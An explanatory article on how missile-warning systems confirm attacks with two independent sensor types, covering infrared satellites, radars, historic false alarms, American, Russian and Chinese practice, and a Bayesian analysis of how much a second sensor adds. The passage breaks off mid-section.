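# Dual phenomenology: confirming a missile attack with two independent sensors, and the states that cannot

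## How a missile attack is detected

A missile-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that a government uses to try to learn, within minutes, whether ballistic missiles are heading for its territory. The United States and the Soviet Union built such systems during the Cold War, Russia inherited the Soviet one, and China is now building its own. These systems rely mainly on two types of sensor. Infrared warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine while it burns. Early-warning radars bounce radio waves off the missile, or off the warhead it has released, to track it through space. Engineers use the term "phenomenology" for the physical effect a sensor responds to, and dual phenomenology is the practice of believing a warning only when two sensors that respond to different effects detect the same event. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have nuclear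 weapons, and Iran, which has none, have far fewer sensors for applying this rule.

### The flight of a ballistic missile

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and coasts the rest of the way. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could shoot down North Korean missiles, divides the flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) into three phases.

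During the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, a missile's engines burn and leave a bright plume of exhaust. This is the only time the missile gives off enough heat for a satellite tens of thousands of kilometres away to pick it out easily.

The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops, and it lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a path from North Korea to the continental United States. The warhead drifts through space with the spent final stage, scraps of insulation and any decoys the attacker has added. Sensors that detect engine plumes can't find these objects because nothing is burning, but radar can track them because they still reflect radio waves.

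The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, at a height of about 100 km. Friction with the air makes it glow, so it is again easy to detect with heat sensors as well as radar, but it lands in less than a minute, which is too late for a useful warning.

### Infrared warning satellites

The longest-serving American warning satellites belong to the Defense Support Program (DSP), which began launching them around 1970. They orbit about 22,000 miles (35,000 km) up, matching the Earth's rotation so that each stays over the same region. According to the AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), a US Air Force teaching text, each satellite spins once every ten seconds, sweeping a bar of more than 6,000 heat detectors across the entire visible face of the Earth.

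The Earth's own brightness, mostly reflected sunlight, can hide a missile's exhaust plume from infrared detectors. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain how the designers dealt with this. The detectors respond only to narrow bands of infrared light, near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, which water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air absorb. Sunlight that bounces off the ground or low cloud has to cross the lower atmosphere twice, and the air absorbs most of it in these bands. Missile exhaust is largely hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, so it shines most strongly at the same wavelengths. Once the missile has climbed above the thick air, its plume stands out against a dark Earth. This delays detection until the missile reaches a height of 10 to 15 km.

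Electronics on board the satellite filter out the parts of the image where brightness changes gradually from place to place, and transmit to the ground every point above a set brightness. Each detector covers a patch of the Earth roughly a kilometre across. Computers compare each bright patch with the same patch ten seconds earlier and ten seconds later. A missile has usually moved into another patch in that time. Forest fires and gas flares at oil fields stay where they are, so the comparison removes most natural and industrial heat sources.

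The American Physical Society expects modern sensors to detect a solid-fuelled North Korean ICBM about 30 seconds after lift-off and a liquid-fuelled one after about 45, and to have a track good enough to aim an interceptor 15 to 20 seconds later. Chinese satellites are apparently slower. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China, excerpted in Erickson (2025), they can detect a missile within about 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes.

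Sunlight remains the classic source of error. The Soviet Union's first warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), viewed American missile fields from the side, across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against the black of space. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the sun, one of these satellites and a missile field in Montana lined up. High clouds over the field seem to have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. The clouds were above most of the air that would have absorbed this light, so the choice of wavelength gave little protection. The system reported one launch and then, as other clouds caught the light, four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles and treated the report as false. The cloud explanation is a reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, but it would explain why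 the Soviet Union apparently stationed another satellite within a year or so to view the same fields from a different angle.

The same glare affects American satellites. In *SBIRS* (2008), a post on Arms Control Wonk, Geoffrey Forden examines a picture taken in November 2006 by a sensor of the newer Space-Based Infrared System, in which low clouds near the edge of the Earth shine brightly. He worries that if a storm front crossed the edge of the Earth at an angle, the sun could light one thundercloud after another, and the bright point would appear to move. It would then pass the test that rules out fires. Taking pictures more often makes such a coincidence less likely, but a system that watches for years will eventually encounter unusual weather.

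### Early-warning radars

A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and detects the echo. The delay gives the distance to the object, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing and height. A computer combines a series of these fixes into a track and works out the object's speed and heading. Because only gravity acts on a warhead in space, the computer can then extend the track to predict the impact point. An infrared satellite predicts the impact point less accurately because it observes the missile only while the engine burns, when the missile can still turn.

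PAVE PAWS is a type of American radar built to watch for missiles launched from submarines. Each of its two sloping faces carries about 1,800 small antennas, and computers steer the beam electronically across the sky in milliseconds. According to the AU Space Primer, the radar can detect an object the size of a small car about 3,000 nautical miles (5,500 km) away, and its job is to estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will probably land. *Sensors and Command and Control*, a chapter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that radars of this class use low radio frequencies, which cover huge volumes of space but give little ability to tell a warhead from the debris around it.

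The horizon usually limits the range of such a radar more than its power does. Radio waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a radar on the ground can detect an object at height *h* only within about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. This distance is about 360 km for an object 10 km up, 1,100 km for one at 100 km, and 1,800 km for one at 250 km. (The atmosphere bends the beam slightly, which extends these distances.) A radar at home therefore cannot observe a launch on another continent and can detect the warhead only after it rises above the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that the Soviet radars alone could give at most 15 minutes of warning, and that adding satellites increased this to perhaps 30. For an intercontinental attack, a radar can thus confirm a satellite's report only about 15 minutes after the report arrives.

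Anything that reflects radio waves can produce a false track. In the best-known case, on 5 October 1960, the new American radar at Thule in Greenland signalled a massive Soviet attack with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent (Wright, 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). The radar was receiving echoes from the rising Moon. The Moon is much too far away to pass for a missile, but a radar that sends pulse after pulse can match a late echo to the wrong pulse and compute a far shorter distance. Such a percentage expresses how well the echoes fit the computer's model of an attack compared with the other explanations its programmers had thought of, so it is meaningless if they left out the true one.

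Satellites are a more routine problem. They cross the radar's field of view all day at speeds close to those of warheads, and operators keep a catalogue of known orbits to rule them out. Meteors also leave echoes. *Meteor Shower Characterization at Kwajalein Missile Range*, by Close, Hunt and colleagues, uses radar data to describe a constant background of stray meteors with heavier bursts during showers. Birds matter less to radars that look up into space than to those that search the lower air for aircraft. They show up well enough there that in 1983, after a dangerous collision between birds and a C-5A transport, the US Air Force asked for a radar to track them. *Project Bird Watch at Dover AFB* (Simkins, VanEtten and Wicks, 1984) describes that project. Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* mentions a Cold War alarm in which the "unidentified aircraft" were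 swans.

### Cruise missiles and glide weapons

Both types of sensor work best against missiles that burn brightly and then fly high, and a cruise missile does neither. It is in effect a small pilotless aircraft whose jet engine gives off much less heat than a rocket, and cloud can hide that heat. At a height of 100 metres, it stays below the horizon of a ground-level radar until it is about 36 km away.

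A rocket carries a hypersonic glide vehicle up, so an infrared satellite detects the launch as it would any other. The glider then separates and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere for thousands of kilometres. At a height of 50 km, it comes over a radar's horizon about 800 km away, whereas a warhead near the top of an intercontinental path is in view from well over 3,000 km. Warning of the launch therefore arrives on time, but the glider's destination remains unknown until late. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for weapons testing, lists a US network of satellites meant to follow hypersonic weapons in flight, and prototypes took part in tests in fiscal year 2025.

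### Detection, discrimination and notification

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises the rules that US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, issued in 2011 for its warning crews. The rules divide warning into three tasks. Detection means picking out an event, such as a launch or a nuclear explosion, from known satellites and from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means using the event's location and direction to work out whether it threatens anyone who matters to the United States. Notification means passing the result to command centres, with the who, what, when and where needed for a decision.

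Past alarms went wrong at different points along this chain. In 1960 and 1983, detection systems reported missiles that did not exist. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Its speed, height and discarded parts resembled those of an American Trident submarine missile, and President Boris Yeltsin became involved before the alert ended. The November 1979 alarm came from a training tape, not the sensors. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, someone had loaded the tape into a warning computer, and a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the screens of three American command posts. Officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars and found no attack in either.

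All four were false alarms, or reports of an attack that was not happening. The opposite error is a missed attack, in which missiles are on their way and the system reports them too late or not at all. Gaps in coverage are enough to cause one. Forden and colleagues calculated in 2000 that Russia had no radar or working satellite covering the Pacific approach, so Trident missiles fired from there could have reached Moscow without warning.

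Designers of a warning system can trade missed launches against false alarms. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) outlines a scheme in which software raises an alert automatically when sensor data cross a preset threshold, such as a certain amount of heat or a ballistic path, and officers at a command centre then review it. A lower threshold catches fainter and earlier signs of a launch but lets through more clouds and meteors. According to the American rules, crews can adjust the rate of false reports but "never" eliminate them. The rules also set the balance differently for different missiles. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, Hayes reports, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, while warning of a nuclear attack on the United States must be as close to error-free as the system can make it.

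Machine learning is another way to make the judgement. A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples ("missile", "sunlit cloud", "satellite") to recognise the patterns of measurements that go with each label. It then assigns new sensor data to the label that fits best, usually with a score for how good the fit is. Saltini and colleagues expect classifiers to separate normal activity from possible threats much faster than present methods do.

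### Launch on warning and riding out an attack

The harm an error does depends on how a government plans to respond to a warning. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before it lands. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the satellites and radars China is developing would give its leaders this option. The option is attractive because missiles in known silos may not survive a first strike, and missiles that can be launched quickly are harder to destroy on the ground. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, finds this reasoning in Chinese military writing, which links rapid response to the arsenal's survival.

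Riding out an attack means waiting until warheads have landed before deciding whether to retaliate. This requires much less of the sensors than launching on warning does, but much more of the weapons, some of which have to survive in hardened silos, at sea or on the move. If an alarm is false, no warheads land, and the government learns of the mistake within the flight time of a missile. A government that launches on warning gives up that check, and it cannot recall its ballistic missiles if the alarm turns out to be false. CSIS therefore judges that a Chinese move to launch on warning would require much more reliable early warning than China has needed so far.

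## What counts as confirmation by two independent sensors

A government that may launch on warning needs a way to check an alarm before the supposed missiles land. The United States does this by comparing data from its satellites and its radars. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), the US senators Hart and Goldwater stress that the radars rely on "a different physical phenomenon" from the satellites.

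Dual phenomenology therefore requires an infrared satellite and a radar to each detect something from its own measurements, and the two detections must fit a single launch in place, time, heading and number of missiles. If a Russian satellite detects one launch from Montana, a Russian radar should find one object about 15 minutes later, on a path that leads back to Montana. If the radar finds ten objects coming from the Norwegian Sea, both alarms remain unconfirmed.

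The two sensors have to measure different physical effects because many false alarms come from things that imitate the effect a sensor measures. Sunlit cloud is bright in the infrared but gives an early-warning radar nothing to track. The rising Moon returned radar echoes in 1960, but there was no burning engine for a satellite to detect. Even a perfect match between the two sensors establishes only that somebody has launched a missile, not what it carries or why they fired it.

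### Checks that resemble dual phenomenology

Several other safeguards involve two of something, and each protects against a narrower set of errors.

Two infrared satellites that view the same plume from different angles provide stereo coverage, which lets a computer fix the missile's position in three dimensions. Stereo coverage also removes some false alarms, because a cloud that reflects sunlight like a mirror does so only in certain directions, and a glint that reaches one satellite will usually miss the other. Forden, writing on Arms Control Wonk, thinks this may be a more important reason for having two satellites than better tracking. According to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, four satellites could have watched the American missile fields around the clock, but Soviet designers planned for up to nine so that the sun would be less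 likely to blind all the satellites observing the same fields. But these satellites all measure heat, and a research rocket or a jet on afterburner is hot from any angle, so a second satellite will detect it too.

Two radars can also both raise a false alarm about the same object. On 3 October 1979, an American radar at Mount Hebo, built to detect submarine-launched missiles, picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. A second radar with the same view could well have tracked the same real object. A satellite would not have detected a launch, because there was none. The second radar would have helped if the fault had been in the first one's electronics.

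A report that arrives over two data links is still one observation. American sensors send each report over a fast line and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. Hayes describes software at the receiving end that deletes the second copy so nobody mistakes it for a second missile. Crews call the error of reporting one missile under two track numbers a "double release".

Requiring two people, or two actions by one person, protects against slips but not against a false signal on the screen. In peacetime, an operator at one of the American stations that warn troops overseas has to take two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice, so a single accidental press doesn't send one. A site commander may drop the second action in a crisis or war. If the signal is false, a second officer looking at the same screen would be misled in the same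 way as the first.

Sensor fusion is the hardest of these to tell apart from dual phenomenology, because it may use the same satellites and radars. A fusion program combines their measurements into one track or judgement. As the Jamestown Foundation explains, this reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps the system working if a sensor fails and speeds up detection. Dual phenomenology gives up some of those advantages to obtain two separate results. If a computer merges a faint heat reading and a doubtful radar echo into one high score, an officer can't tell whether the radar alone would have reported a missile unless the system has also kept each sensor's result. A fused system can therefore meet the definition only if its operators can trace each detection to the type of sensor that made it.

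### American practice

Strategic Command's Instruction 534-16, the 2011 rules for its warning crews, describes in unusual public detail how the United States applies the idea. The command released a censored copy to the Nautilus Institute, a research group, in 2018. Newer rules may have replaced it.

The instruction defines "warning coverage" as the ability to detect launches of ICBMs and submarine missiles by dual phenomenology. Warning crews determine this coverage from two ratings, one for infrared sensors and one for radars. Each rating is green if the sensors cover 75 percent or more of a defined threat area, yellow if they cover 25 to 74.9 percent, and red if they cover less than 25 percent. The instruction has a similar rating for sensors that detect nuclear explosions, but it doesn't count towards warning coverage, presumably because an explosion comes too late to serve as a warning.

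Two green ratings don't guarantee that both kinds of sensor cover most of an area. If satellites and radars each cover 75 percent of it, they may miss different quarters, so the overlap could be as small as 50 percent. With two yellow ratings of 50 percent, there might be no overlap at all.

These ratings describe what the sensors can confirm, but they don't require anyone to wait for confirmation. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, the decision whether to wait was made through a series of conference calls. Duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference" to discuss any ambiguous report. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, thought a threat was possible, senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined a "threat assessment conference". A "missile attack conference" would have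 included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

*Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes how confirmation was meant to move a report up these levels. A threat assessment conference usually followed when a satellite reported a launch and a radar confirmed it. NORAD expressed high confidence only if more than one radar confirmed the launch, and high confidence was normally required for a missile attack conference. Events at the time fit this description poorly. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980. One followed the Mount Hebo radar's report of a falling rocket body, and two followed computer faults when no sensor had reported anything.

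The requirement also appears to have loosened in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (the prior judgement of whether an attack was likely). Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In quiet times, intelligence gave no sign of an attack, so a satellite and a radar both had to report one. In a crisis, intelligence could supply one of the two signs, so a single false alarm from a satellite or radar could be enough. NORAD was even prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. If Blair was right, NORAD required two independent sensors in peacetime but not in a crisis, when a mistake was most dangerous. His account concerns the Cold War, though, and today's procedures are secret.

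### "Assured" warning for short-range missiles

The instruction puts speed ahead of certainty when short-range missiles are fired at troops or allies overseas, because the missiles arrive so soon. It calls this "assured" warning, which is a little misleading because commanders are assured only of a fast report, which may be wrong.

The instruction also sets a different coverage standard for this kind of warning. An area rates as green only if satellites have stereo coverage of all of it, so the second look comes from another infrared satellite, not a radar. American ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan could take data directly from as many as three satellites and warn nearby forces without waiting for a centre in the United States. The first station to detect a launch opened a conference call and announced the launch and its country of origin. After this warning had gone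 out, the Missile Warning Center worked out whether the event was real, and if it wasn't, the station sent a cancellation.

This trade-off is sensible when the usual response is to send people into shelters, because a false alarm does little harm, while a late warning may lead to deaths. But it depends on keeping such reports separate from warnings of nuclear attack on the United States, and the two systems share satellites and ground stations. The errors that crews must correct under the instruction include "mistyping", which covers reporting a regional missile as a strategic one. Hayes worries that an error in a regional war could now spread through this central system within minutes, whereas the looser links between regional commands in the 1980s might have contained it.

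### Soviet and Russian practice

Soviet designers adopted the same principle in 1972, when they proposed combining satellites and radars that would detect missiles by different physical means. The first warning radars had entered service in 1970, but the satellites did not join them on full duty until 1982. A third type of sensor, radars that bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to detect launches beyond the horizon, never worked well enough to be useful.

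The satellites' designers also built them to watch only the ICBM fields in the United States, not launches from the sea. Soviet planners thought that submarine missiles alone could not destroy enough of their forces to justify the expense of watching for them. If a radar detected a submarine missile, no satellite could confirm it. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, Podvig (1994) concludes that the Soviet Union also never completed its radar network, so it could not apply the two-sensor principle strictly.

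The procedures seem to have allowed for this. According to a book edited by Podvig, cited by Barrett and colleagues, a "missile attack" signal can be sent on radar data alone. In that case the radars may have to track the target for longer and meet stricter criteria for identifying it. Extra tracking time is a reasonable substitute for a second sensor when the problem is noise, because random echoes rarely follow a ballistic path for long, but it doesn't protect against mistaking a real rocket launched for a harmless purpose for an attack.

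According to the same book, the satellites' signal normally helps to activate Kazbek, the network that carries the leaders' orders to the nuclear forces. In a crisis, once those forces are on high alert, the signal "may not play such a significant role", because they would already have taken some of the steps it normally triggers. Blair reported something similar of NORAD, though by a different mechanism, since political tension there could stand in for a sensor.

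Russian officials have at times played down the need for satellites. In February 2015, when the old satellites were at the end of their lives and no replacements were in orbit, a Defence Ministry source told the newspaper Kommersant that radar still provided cover and that satellites detect a launch only "about a minute earlier" (reported in English by The Moscow Times, 2015). That might be true of a submarine missile fired close to a Russian radar, but it can't be true of an ICBM from Montana, which stays below the radars' horizon for much of its flight. Satellites also provide a way to check radar warnings, and Russia had no way to do this from space during the gap.

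Russia's satellite coverage has improved since. *Early warning*, a reference page on Russia's strategic defences, estimates that four satellites of a new type may have been working in January 2026. Four are probably enough to watch all likely launch areas continuously, including the oceans, but reliable detection would probably take ten. According to The War Zone's *Take A Rare Look Inside Russia's Doomsday Ballistic Missile Warning System*, when a satellite detects a launch, a ground centre assesses how reliable the detection is, and an automated voice then announces "Attention. Launch. First echelon." The "first echelon" is evidently the satellites, so the crew can tell from the announcement which type of sensor has reported.

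### China

China now has both types of sensor and could apply the rule. In a study for the Jamestown Foundation published in April 2026, Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom judge that it probably doesn't, based on what Chinese military researchers publish and what the armed forces reward. A 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence found the writers mainly concerned with missed attacks, while American analysts worried more about false alarms. In 2025, a publication of China's National Defense University reported praise for a Rocket Force research director who had removed security measures that slowed command and control. Chinese work on false alarms mostly proposes better filters and machine-learning programs that fuse data from several sensors, and hardly any of it proposes a rule about who must confirm what.

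There is some evidence on the other side. A 2021 article in the armed forces' newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation, and in 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control is compatible with dual phenomenology but doesn't require it, since the person deciding may see only a single fused result.

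Richter and Tom say they can't reach high confidence. They would revise their view if they found that fused results were only advisory, that separate programs assessed each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more openly. The main weakness of their case is that it draws conclusions about a secret procedure from its absence in journals. The American instruction stayed out of public view for seven years, and someone reading only American engineering papers in that time might have learned little about it. Their judgement is plausible, but it is better evidence about Chinese priorities than about the procedure Chinese command posts follow.

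### Four false alarms

None of the best-known false alarms of the past half-century satisfied the rule, because in each case at least one type of sensor did not report a missile.

| Incident | Infrared satellites | Radars | Origin of the false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | No missiles | No missiles | Simulated attack in a NORAD computer |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | No missiles | No missiles | Failed chip in a message-sending device |
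| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Five launches | Nothing to track | Sunlight, probably reflected from high cloud |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | No known report | One missile | A real research rocket |

In 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers when its output passed into the live warning display, for reasons that engineers could not reproduce. This account comes from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, and it corrects the usual story that somebody loaded the wrong tape. Wright, in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), stresses that the warning was convincing because it had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles, whereas earlier false warnings had looked like glitches.

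Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone that 250 missiles were coming, and in a second call that there were 2,200. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

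It is less clear how quickly the sensor data resolved the alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. According to a later National Security Archive summary, NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an "attack was underway". The two times may be measured from different moments. If they aren't, NORAD reached its conclusion after the satellite data had failed to support it.

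At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed incoming ICBMs. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's command post also received signs of submarine-launched missiles.

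NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip had failed and was replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD had no display of its own outgoing messages, so its staff could not tell what the other posts were receiving.

Hart and Goldwater found that the officers rejected the alarm within minutes because the sensors had reported nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were getting different numbers. The officers could check the sensors because the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars had direct lines to all four posts. But the northern radars that would have tracked ICBMs reported only through NORAD, which was also sending the false numbers. In an ICBM attack, then, the other posts could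 get data from only one of the two types of sensor without going through NORAD.

Three days later, NORAD set off the alarm again while running the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that afternoon, notes that some bomber crews started their engines again. On 12 June and again on 27 June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered forces not to move in response to computer-generated threat data unless "direct sensor data" confirmed the threat, according to a command history held by the National Security Archive. Until then, Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Engineers also changed the test messages so they no longer resembled warnings. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by congressional auditors, describes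 a separate test centre that NORAD built to keep simulated attacks out of the live computers.

In 1983, all five launches shown on Petrov's screen came from one satellite, so together they were only one piece of evidence. Podvig adds that the satellites had been on full duty for only a year and that investigators blamed software that could not handle reflected sunlight properly. A strict two-sensor rule would have rejected the alarm because there were no missiles for the radars to find, but only after about 15 minutes, by which time real missiles would have risen above the radars' horizon. Petrov decided sooner by asking whether an attack of five missiles made sense.

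In 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket launched from Norway, although *Strategic Command and Control*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, calls the episode a "major malfunction". The operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty passed the alert to the highest level, perhaps because he feared that a single warhead exploding high above Russia would disable its communications before a larger attack. Kazbek then came into operation.

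Russia's satellites were watching the American missile fields that day. If they reported no launches there, Russian leaders had good reason to doubt that a large attack had begun. But the satellites did not watch the area off Norway, so they could neither confirm nor rule out a submarine launch there. The leaders had a warning from only one type of sensor.

A satellite with a view of the area would probably have made things worse at first, because it would have detected the research rocket's burning engine and confirmed the radar detection. An accurate launch point on land might then have helped to rule out a submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, and that information would have been more useful than either sensor if it had reached the radar crews.

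### Which errors the rule screens out

The rule works best on errors that begin inside one type of sensor or with something that imitates the effect that sensor measures. Examples include the sunlight in 1983, the Moon in 1960, and the falling rocket body at Mount Hebo.

Faults in computers and communications are a harder case. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, counts the 1980 chip failure among the events that dual phenomenology does not prevent, because the error arose outside the sensors. The error did arise there, but this assessment is too pessimistic about how the alarm ended. In both 1979 and 1980, people rejected the warning partly because neither the satellites nor the radars had reported an attack. They could check this because they could get the sensor data by a route that avoided the faulty equipment. Someone who had only the final display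 in 1979 would have seen what looked like a complete and consistent attack.

The rule doesn't help when somebody misunderstands a real missile, and it may add false confidence. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. One flew on a course that seemed at first to threaten the United States, and NORAD's partners held a threat assessment conference. Satellite and radar data on that missile could have matched perfectly. Barrett expects more such cases as more countries acquire ballistic missiles, and if the United States puts conventional warheads on missiles that Russia associates with nuclear warheads.

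Requiring two sensors can also lead a government to dismiss a real attack. If radars report missiles in an area that only radars cover, the satellites will detect nothing whether or not the attack is real. Officers can treat the lack of a detection as evidence against an attack only if they know that the sensor was working and had the right area in view, so the American coverage ratings matter as much as the alarms.

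Barrett describes an imaginary case in which Russian operators would not know whether an attack was under way. The only satellite in position detects flares near the American missile fields. Before the operators can tell whether the flares are launches, burning gas or sunlight on cloud, orbital debris destroys the satellite. They have one unconfirmed alarm and a lost sensor, and in a crisis the loss might look like sabotage. They turn to the radars, but one of those facing north has been failing its reliability tests.

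## How much certainty a second sensor adds

An officer with one unconfirmed alarm has to judge how likely it is that an attack is under way. Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory, shows how far a new piece of evidence should move such a judgement. Its simplest form uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after a report = odds before it × (chance of the report if there is an attack ÷ chance of the report if there is none)

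The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A report that is 900 times as likely during an attack as at other times multiplies the odds of an attack by 900, whatever they were before.

### One report and two

Governments keep the performance of their sensors secret, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the odds of an attack in any half hour are one in a million, and a sensor detects 90 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the half hours without one. The sensor would raise 17 or 18 false alarms a year, though an attack would come only about once in 57 years.

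The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. One report raises the odds from one in a million to 900 in a million, a probability of about 0.09 percent, so the alarm is still almost certainly false.

Suppose a second sensor with the same performance also reports an attack. If the two are independent, meaning that a false alarm in one doesn't make a false alarm in the other more likely, their ratios multiply. The odds become 900 × 900 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.81 to 1, and the probability of an attack is about 45 percent. Even when two quite good sensors report an attack, a false alarm is still slightly more likely than a real attack, because attacks are so rare.

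Most of this gain depends on the sensors being independent. If the second sensor gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when the first one does, its likelihood ratio is only 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, and the two reports together give an attack probability of about 0.8 percent. In a billion half hours there are about 1,000 attacks, and both sensors detect 810 of them. The first sensor also raises about a million false alarms. An independent second sensor confirms 1,000 of these, but one with the 10 percent shared error rate confirms 100,000, far more than the 810 real attacks. Even a 1 percent shared error rate reduces the probability from 45 percent to about 7.5 percent.

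Requiring both reports also leaves more attacks unconfirmed. If the sensors miss attacks independently, both will detect an attack only 81 percent of the time, so the unconfirmed share rises from 10 percent to 19 percent.

The odds of an attack before the report matter as much as the sensors. The table shows the same calculation for a crisis in which officials put those odds at one in a thousand.

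| Evidence | Probability of attack, calm (prior odds one in a million) | Probability of attack, crisis (prior odds one in a thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports | 0.09% | 47% |
| Two independent sensors report | 45% | 99.9% |
| Two report, but the second errs in 10% of the first's false alarms | 0.8% | 89% |
| One reports; the other has a view and reports nothing | 0.009% | 8% |
| One reports; the other has no view | 0.09% | 47% |

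One sensor report in the crisis gives about as much certainty as two in calm times. Bruce Blair described a practice at NORAD that follows this logic, in which intelligence that an attack was likely could take the place of a second sensor. But the higher starting odds come from people's judgment of an adversary, which may be wrong. If it is, the calculation makes an ordinary false alarm look like a near-certain attack.

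When a real missile isn't part of an attack, a second report of it adds almost nothing, because its likelihood ratio on the question of attack is close to 1. The radar's useful contribution is the predicted impact point. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy officer, describes how American crews processed every test as a regular launch until the predicted impact point, usually in the ocean, showed that the missile was no threat.

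This prediction can itself cause alarm. Odom (1980), in *Memorandum From the Military Assistant to the President's Assistant for National Security*, reported that during Soviet training launches that March, the "fan" of one missile's track (the area it might reach) included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### When the second sensor reports nothing

A missing report is also evidence, provided the sensor could have detected the attack. With the same illustrative numbers, a sensor with the right area in view will report nothing in 10 percent of attacks and in 99.9 percent of the half hours without one. The likelihood ratio is about 0.1, so the missing report cuts the odds of an attack to about a tenth.

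For a large attack, the effect is much stronger. If the sensor had a 90 percent chance of detecting each missile, independently of the others, it would miss all the missiles in a three-missile attack only once in a thousand times, and it would practically never miss every missile in an attack of hundreds. The remaining doubt is whether the sensor and its data link were working. The American satellites had overlapping coverage of the Soviet Union, according to Marsh, so a single broken satellite could not easily have explained the missing reports in November 1979.

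If the second sensor can't see the event, it will report nothing whether or not there is an attack. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the lack of a report doesn't change the odds given by the first sensor. In 1995, for example, Russian satellites could not have seen a submarine launch off Norway.

Partial coverage falls in between. Suppose an officer knows only that satellites cover 75 percent of the area an attack might come from, the American threshold for a green rating. The chance that they detect an attack is then 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68 percent. A missing report cuts the odds of an attack to about a third of their previous value, instead of a tenth with full coverage. If the radar track shows where the missile came from, the officer can make a better estimate by checking whether the satellites had that spot in view.

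In a thin network, most attack routes have at most one type of sensor watching them, so for most alarms the missing second report will have a likelihood ratio of 1. A strict two-sensor rule would prevent any response before impact to an attack on those routes, however good the first sensor was. Dropping the rule would leave the government with the figures in the table's first row.

### Chance overlaps and shared causes

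Bayes' rule applies to a single moment. Over years of operation, it also matters how often two false alarms will happen to coincide. For two independent sensors, the expected number of overlaps per year is

2 × λ₁ × λ₂ × τ

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the false alarms per year on each sensor, and τ is the largest gap, as a fraction of a year, at which operators would still take two alarms for one event. The formula follows from a simple count. Each alarm on the first sensor has a window of length τ before it and another after it. On average, 2 × λ₂ × τ alarms from the second sensor fall in those windows, and there are λ₁ such occasions a year.

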